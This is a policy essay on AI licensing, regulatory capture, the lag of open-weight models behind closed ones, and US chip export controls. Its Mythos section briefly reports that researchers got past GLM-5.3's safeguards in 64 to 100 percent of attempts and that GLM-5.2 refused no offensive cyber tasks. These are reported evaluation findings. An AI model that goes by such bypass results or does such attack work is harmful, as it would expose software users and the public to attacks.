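The closest evidence again comes from medical devices. The European Union has traditionally required less testing than the United States before a device goes on sale. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to estimate how much testing benefits buyers and how much expense and delay it adds. They found signs that buyers learned something useful about the products from the stricter American testing. In their model, the American level of testing was indistinguishable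 from the level that would most benefit buyers and sellers combined, and Europe would have gained from more testing. Monitoring products after they went on sale could have increased the benefit further.

This supports testing, but it doesn't show that small companies gained from it, because the total benefit can rise even if fewer companies enter. When the FDA relaxed approval for the devices Rogers studied, more newcomers entered, so the money and time they saved mattered more to them than any trust they lost. However, buyers already understood those devices, and approval may be worth more to a newcomer whose product is unfamiliar.

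Vendors that help websites comply with privacy law did gain directly from new rules in Europe. Websites' use of them more than doubled, according to Johnson and colleagues. An AI license would probably create similar work for companies that test models, some of them small.

### Did companies want licensing to hold back rivals?

Whether a license would harm small companies is a separate question from whether companies proposed it for selfish reasons, so the accusation of regulatory capture needs its own evidence.

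Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Congress never adopted the 2023 licensing proposals, so critics could show at most that companies attempted capture. Evidence of an attempt might include internal estimates of what a license would cost competitors, or private lobbying for conditions that the company already met and its rivals could not. Lobbying against exemptions for small developers would also count. Altman publicly asked for such exemptions, which is some evidence against the accusation, although they would not have helped rivals close to OpenAI in size.

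Most information of this kind is private, so Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and research groups about what they had seen. They did not approach employees of companies that developed general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Companies' use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews. One of those experts thought AI companies were not yet trying to keep out rivals, because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. Another, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant to "billion-dollar training runs".

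A former congressional staffer described a subtler motive, which is that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up and it does not. Amodei's request for compulsory tests is consistent with this motive, since Anthropic had already promised similar tests, but it is equally consistent with a belief that the tests were useful. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy, but they were speaking in early 2024, when there was little such policy.

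The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of those working on it that year, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Those totals include companies on both sides of the licensing debate. American disclosure forms list the subjects and bills a lobbyist worked on and the money involved, but not which side the client took. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted a license to protect themselves from competition, they would have had reason to push harder for it in private.

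Later research has mostly found companies resisting regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) read 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of what they classed as mechanisms of capture. The argument that regulation stifles innovation, which the startups also made, was one of the most common to accompany these mechanisms. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the articles covered negotiations over the EU AI Act and summits in Britain, South Korea and France, so they offer little evidence about licensing in Washington. Birhane and colleagues also stress that they did not measure the extent of capture.

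Backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, formed a new political fund with tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Andreessen had earlier talked of a cartel, but his firm and Brockman were now paying for the same campaign.

Companies can also influence a regulator by supplying it with information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little sign that companies could capture regulators through public comments alone. But comments are the most visible channel, and a company with something to hide would be more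 likely to use a private meeting.

A licensing agency could still be easy to capture after Congress created it, partly because companies would know more than their regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that the risk is higher where technology changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the resources, as in AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues against a central regulator, but concedes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It also expects pressure from groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and health care companies. These groups might want an agency to refuse licenses to both large and small developers.

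Altman and Anthropic both later backed away from requiring approval before release, but the reversal can't show what either company wanted in 2023, because it fits several explanations. A self-interested company might have favored a license in 2023, when it was ahead and expected to get one easily, and opposed it once approval threatened to slow its own releases. A sincere company might have come to fear Chinese competition more, which is close to the reason Altman gave. Supporting a license in 2023 may also have carried little risk, since Congress was unlikely to act soon and senators were pleased to hear it.

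### The missing evidence

Researchers could learn something about market entry from the AI laws California and New York have already passed. If unusually many developers stayed just below the laws' thresholds of $500 million in revenue or 10²⁶ operations, the rules would be affecting how companies grow. Finding no effect would be less informative about licensing, because neither state requires a license.

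A real licensing regime, such as the one in Schiff's MONITOR Act, would provide a better test if the agency published each applicant's size, costs, waiting time and result. The critics would be right if small developers waited longer or were refused more often than large ones whose models tested equally well. Researchers would also need to count the companies that never applied. Rogers was able to make a similar comparison for medical devices because the FDA changed the rules for some types and not others. Congress could make such a comparison possible for AI by introducing licenses in stages.

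OpenAI's and Microsoft's motives are harder to establish. The most useful evidence would be what they told lawmakers privately in 2023 about small developers and open-weight models, and any internal forecasts of how a license would affect their rivals. A congressional committee could subpoena those documents.

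## Did capabilities spread as Nvidia predicted?

Nvidia's Dally told the senators that developers in other countries would build whatever models an American license held back. His claim combined two predictions, that strong models would appear outside the leading American companies and that nobody controlled a chokepoint that could slow them down. By December 2026 Chinese companies were publishing models only months behind the best American ones, so Dally was largely right about the spread. It is less clear whether he was right about the chokepoint, because those companies still relied on American chips and didn't have enough of them.

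### From Llama to Kimi

The first strong open-weight models came from an American company, Meta. In the summer of 2023 it released Llama 2 70B, which the research firm SemiAnalysis describes as the first open model to approach the frontier. The LLaMA leak earlier that year had already shown how easily a finished model could spread. Dally's argument also required that developers abroad be able to train comparable models, and neither event showed that they could.

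Better evidence came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had announced its first such model, o1, only four months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Nvidia's share price fell almost 20 percent within days. Other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek, and by late 2025 the top Chinese open-weight models were better than any American one.

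*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, the lag is the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
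| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | November 4, 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 1, 2026 | 175 |

The lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it and 93 days behind on December 3, hence the figure of about three months. By then Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

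DeepSeek-R1 looks surprisingly slow in this table for a model that caused such alarm. According to Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the gap in benchmark scores between open and closed models was 8 percentage points in January 2024, close to zero after R1, and 3.3 points in mid-2026. Both measurements can be right, because R1 scored about as well as the best closed models, but a closed model had reached that level four months earlier.

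### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag using its own index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. This method favored open models, because it counted one as having caught up if it scored higher in as few as 5 percent of the samples the researchers drew to allow for uncertainty. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

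The gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. In October 2026, Barry compared models on Epoch's cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the two headline figures differ in date and model as well as subject. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

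These figures may also understate how far behind open models are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively than closed developers do. Neither Raschka nor Epoch AI could count the strong models that closed developers haven't released.

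A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Task length is the time a human expert would need. At that doubling rate, a model with a lead of six to seven months could complete tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. Newer models have since exceeded the trend.

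Someone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The file would fit on a portable drive, as Dally said of large models in 2023, but most offices would not have room for the chips. People without the hardware can still rent access from any cloud company that has enough chips to run the model.

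### What the chip controls did

In October 2023 the United States extended its year-old limits on chip sales to China to cover less powerful chips and more countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in data centers elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as companies built data centers there to serve Chinese customers.

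Moonshot trained a model close to the frontier despite the controls. The company reportedly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including the restricted Blackwell line (Asianet Newsable, *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*). White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that it had used Blackwell servers in Thailand.

The same report describes a shortage. No single Chinese cloud provider had enough Blackwell chips, so Moonshot had to combine capacity from at least two. Demand for Kimi K3 then forced Moonshot to stop taking new subscribers within 48 hours. Customers for large servers with Chinese chips reportedly waited as long as six months. Dally had said that buyers who couldn't get Nvidia's chips would buy from someone else, but Moonshot went to considerable trouble to get Nvidia's.

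Chinese developers also designed many open-weight models to run on less computing power, partly because of the American restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. This is close to what Dally warned of, except that the alternative to American chips was partly better software.

Epoch AI had put the average open-weight lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in early 2026. The size of the gap alone doesn't show how much time the controls gained. They may have made little difference, or Chinese companies may have caught up completely without them.

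### The 2026 rule on remote access

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, was meant to close the rental route. It requires a license when a data center anywhere in the world uses controlled American chips to give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across linked data centers, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a training run between two sites. Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

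The limit is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. On those assumptions, 750 chips would complete about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, its January 2026 model. At that rate, the training run would take more than seven months, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take over ten years.

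Moonshot expects the rule to hurt it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the company normally leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. One of them said that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall, and expected the next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027.

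If Moonshot published a model three months behind the frontier and nobody else published a better one, the lag would grow to nine months just before its next release on the old schedule, or 15 months on the new one. Other companies would probably fill part of that gap. The forecast also comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete cutoff, though Moonshot was already looking for computing power in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

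Chips were not the only constraint, according to The Business Times' sources, who said Z.ai and Moonshot had both slowed down partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation of their models. One source said Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models instead, though Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Dally didn't mention dependence on American models in 2023. If it is as strong as the sources suggest, American companies have been contributing to their Chinese rivals' progress and have some power to withhold that help.

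The rule may also face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority to regulate this.

### What spread means for a license

A license can keep a capability from existing only if it covers everyone able to create it. An American license to train would not have applied to Moonshot or Z.ai. Even if it had stopped every American company from making open-weight models, the best one in the world in December 2026 would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro.

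Other countries could adopt the same license, but many of these models would fall below the usual compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took fewer operations than either the European threshold of 10²⁵ or the American threshold of 10²⁶. By its estimates, Kimi K2.5 also took only about a quarter as much compute to train as the original GPT-4, which scores far lower on Epoch AI's index.

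In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a presumption that officials would refuse, except for exports to a group of close partners such as Britain and Japan. The rule did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it with the November 2026 rule on remote access.

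Foreign competition is less of a problem for a license that makes companies test what they sell in the United States. A regulator could demand the same evidence from Moonshot before it sold subscriptions to Americans, or from an American cloud company before it offered Kimi to its customers. People could still download Kimi's weights and run them privately, so the license would do more to protect ordinary customers than to stop a determined attacker.

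Such a license would be worth little unless it covered open-weight models. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Licensing only closed models would burden the products that have stronger safeguards and give customers a reason to switch to open ones. Some customers may already have switched for a similar reason. Hindustan Times attributed part of the growing use of Chinese models to the American government's unpredictable decisions about who could use the newest American ones.

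### What a few months are worth

The best test so far of whether a lag is useful came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and build working attacks on its own. Anthropic announced it in the spring of 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's new model was also strong at building complete attacks. Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past the Z.ai model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others can check Anthropic's results because the Z.ai model's weights are public.

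In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. The vulnerabilities that defenders found are a good reason to disagree, at least for cybersecurity. However, after a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

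Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back. A license could require every American developer to do the same with a model that dangerous, so a head start of several months would depend less on one company's judgment. The benefit would be smaller for biological weapons, the danger Amodei emphasized in 2023, because a software update can't protect people from a new pathogen.

The lag also limits how long a regulator could take to review a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. If officials had held Fable 5.1 for three months, people could have downloaded a model of similar ability before they could legally buy Fable 5.1. That assumes Moonshot would have kept to its schedule, which is doubtful if it was training its models on American models' answers. The voluntary review in Trump's June 2026 order, which takes up to 30 days, would fit within the lag,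 but the six-month review in the earlier startup example would not.

Researchers can use the remote-access rule to test Dally's second prediction. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, so if chips are a chokepoint, it should fall further behind in 2027 than Chinese developers who mostly use chips at home. Since all of them face the same defenses against distillation, comparing them would help separate the effect of chip access from the effect of those defenses. Private benchmarks would be best for this comparison because developers can't tune their models to them. Dally's case would become much stronger if a company matched frontier models using only Chinese chips and no answers from American models.

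The value of the lag depends on how people use it. For the vulnerabilities that Mythos found, researchers could count how many users had installed fixes by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. If most had, a license that secured a similar delay for the next dangerous model would have a clear benefit to weigh against its drawbacks.
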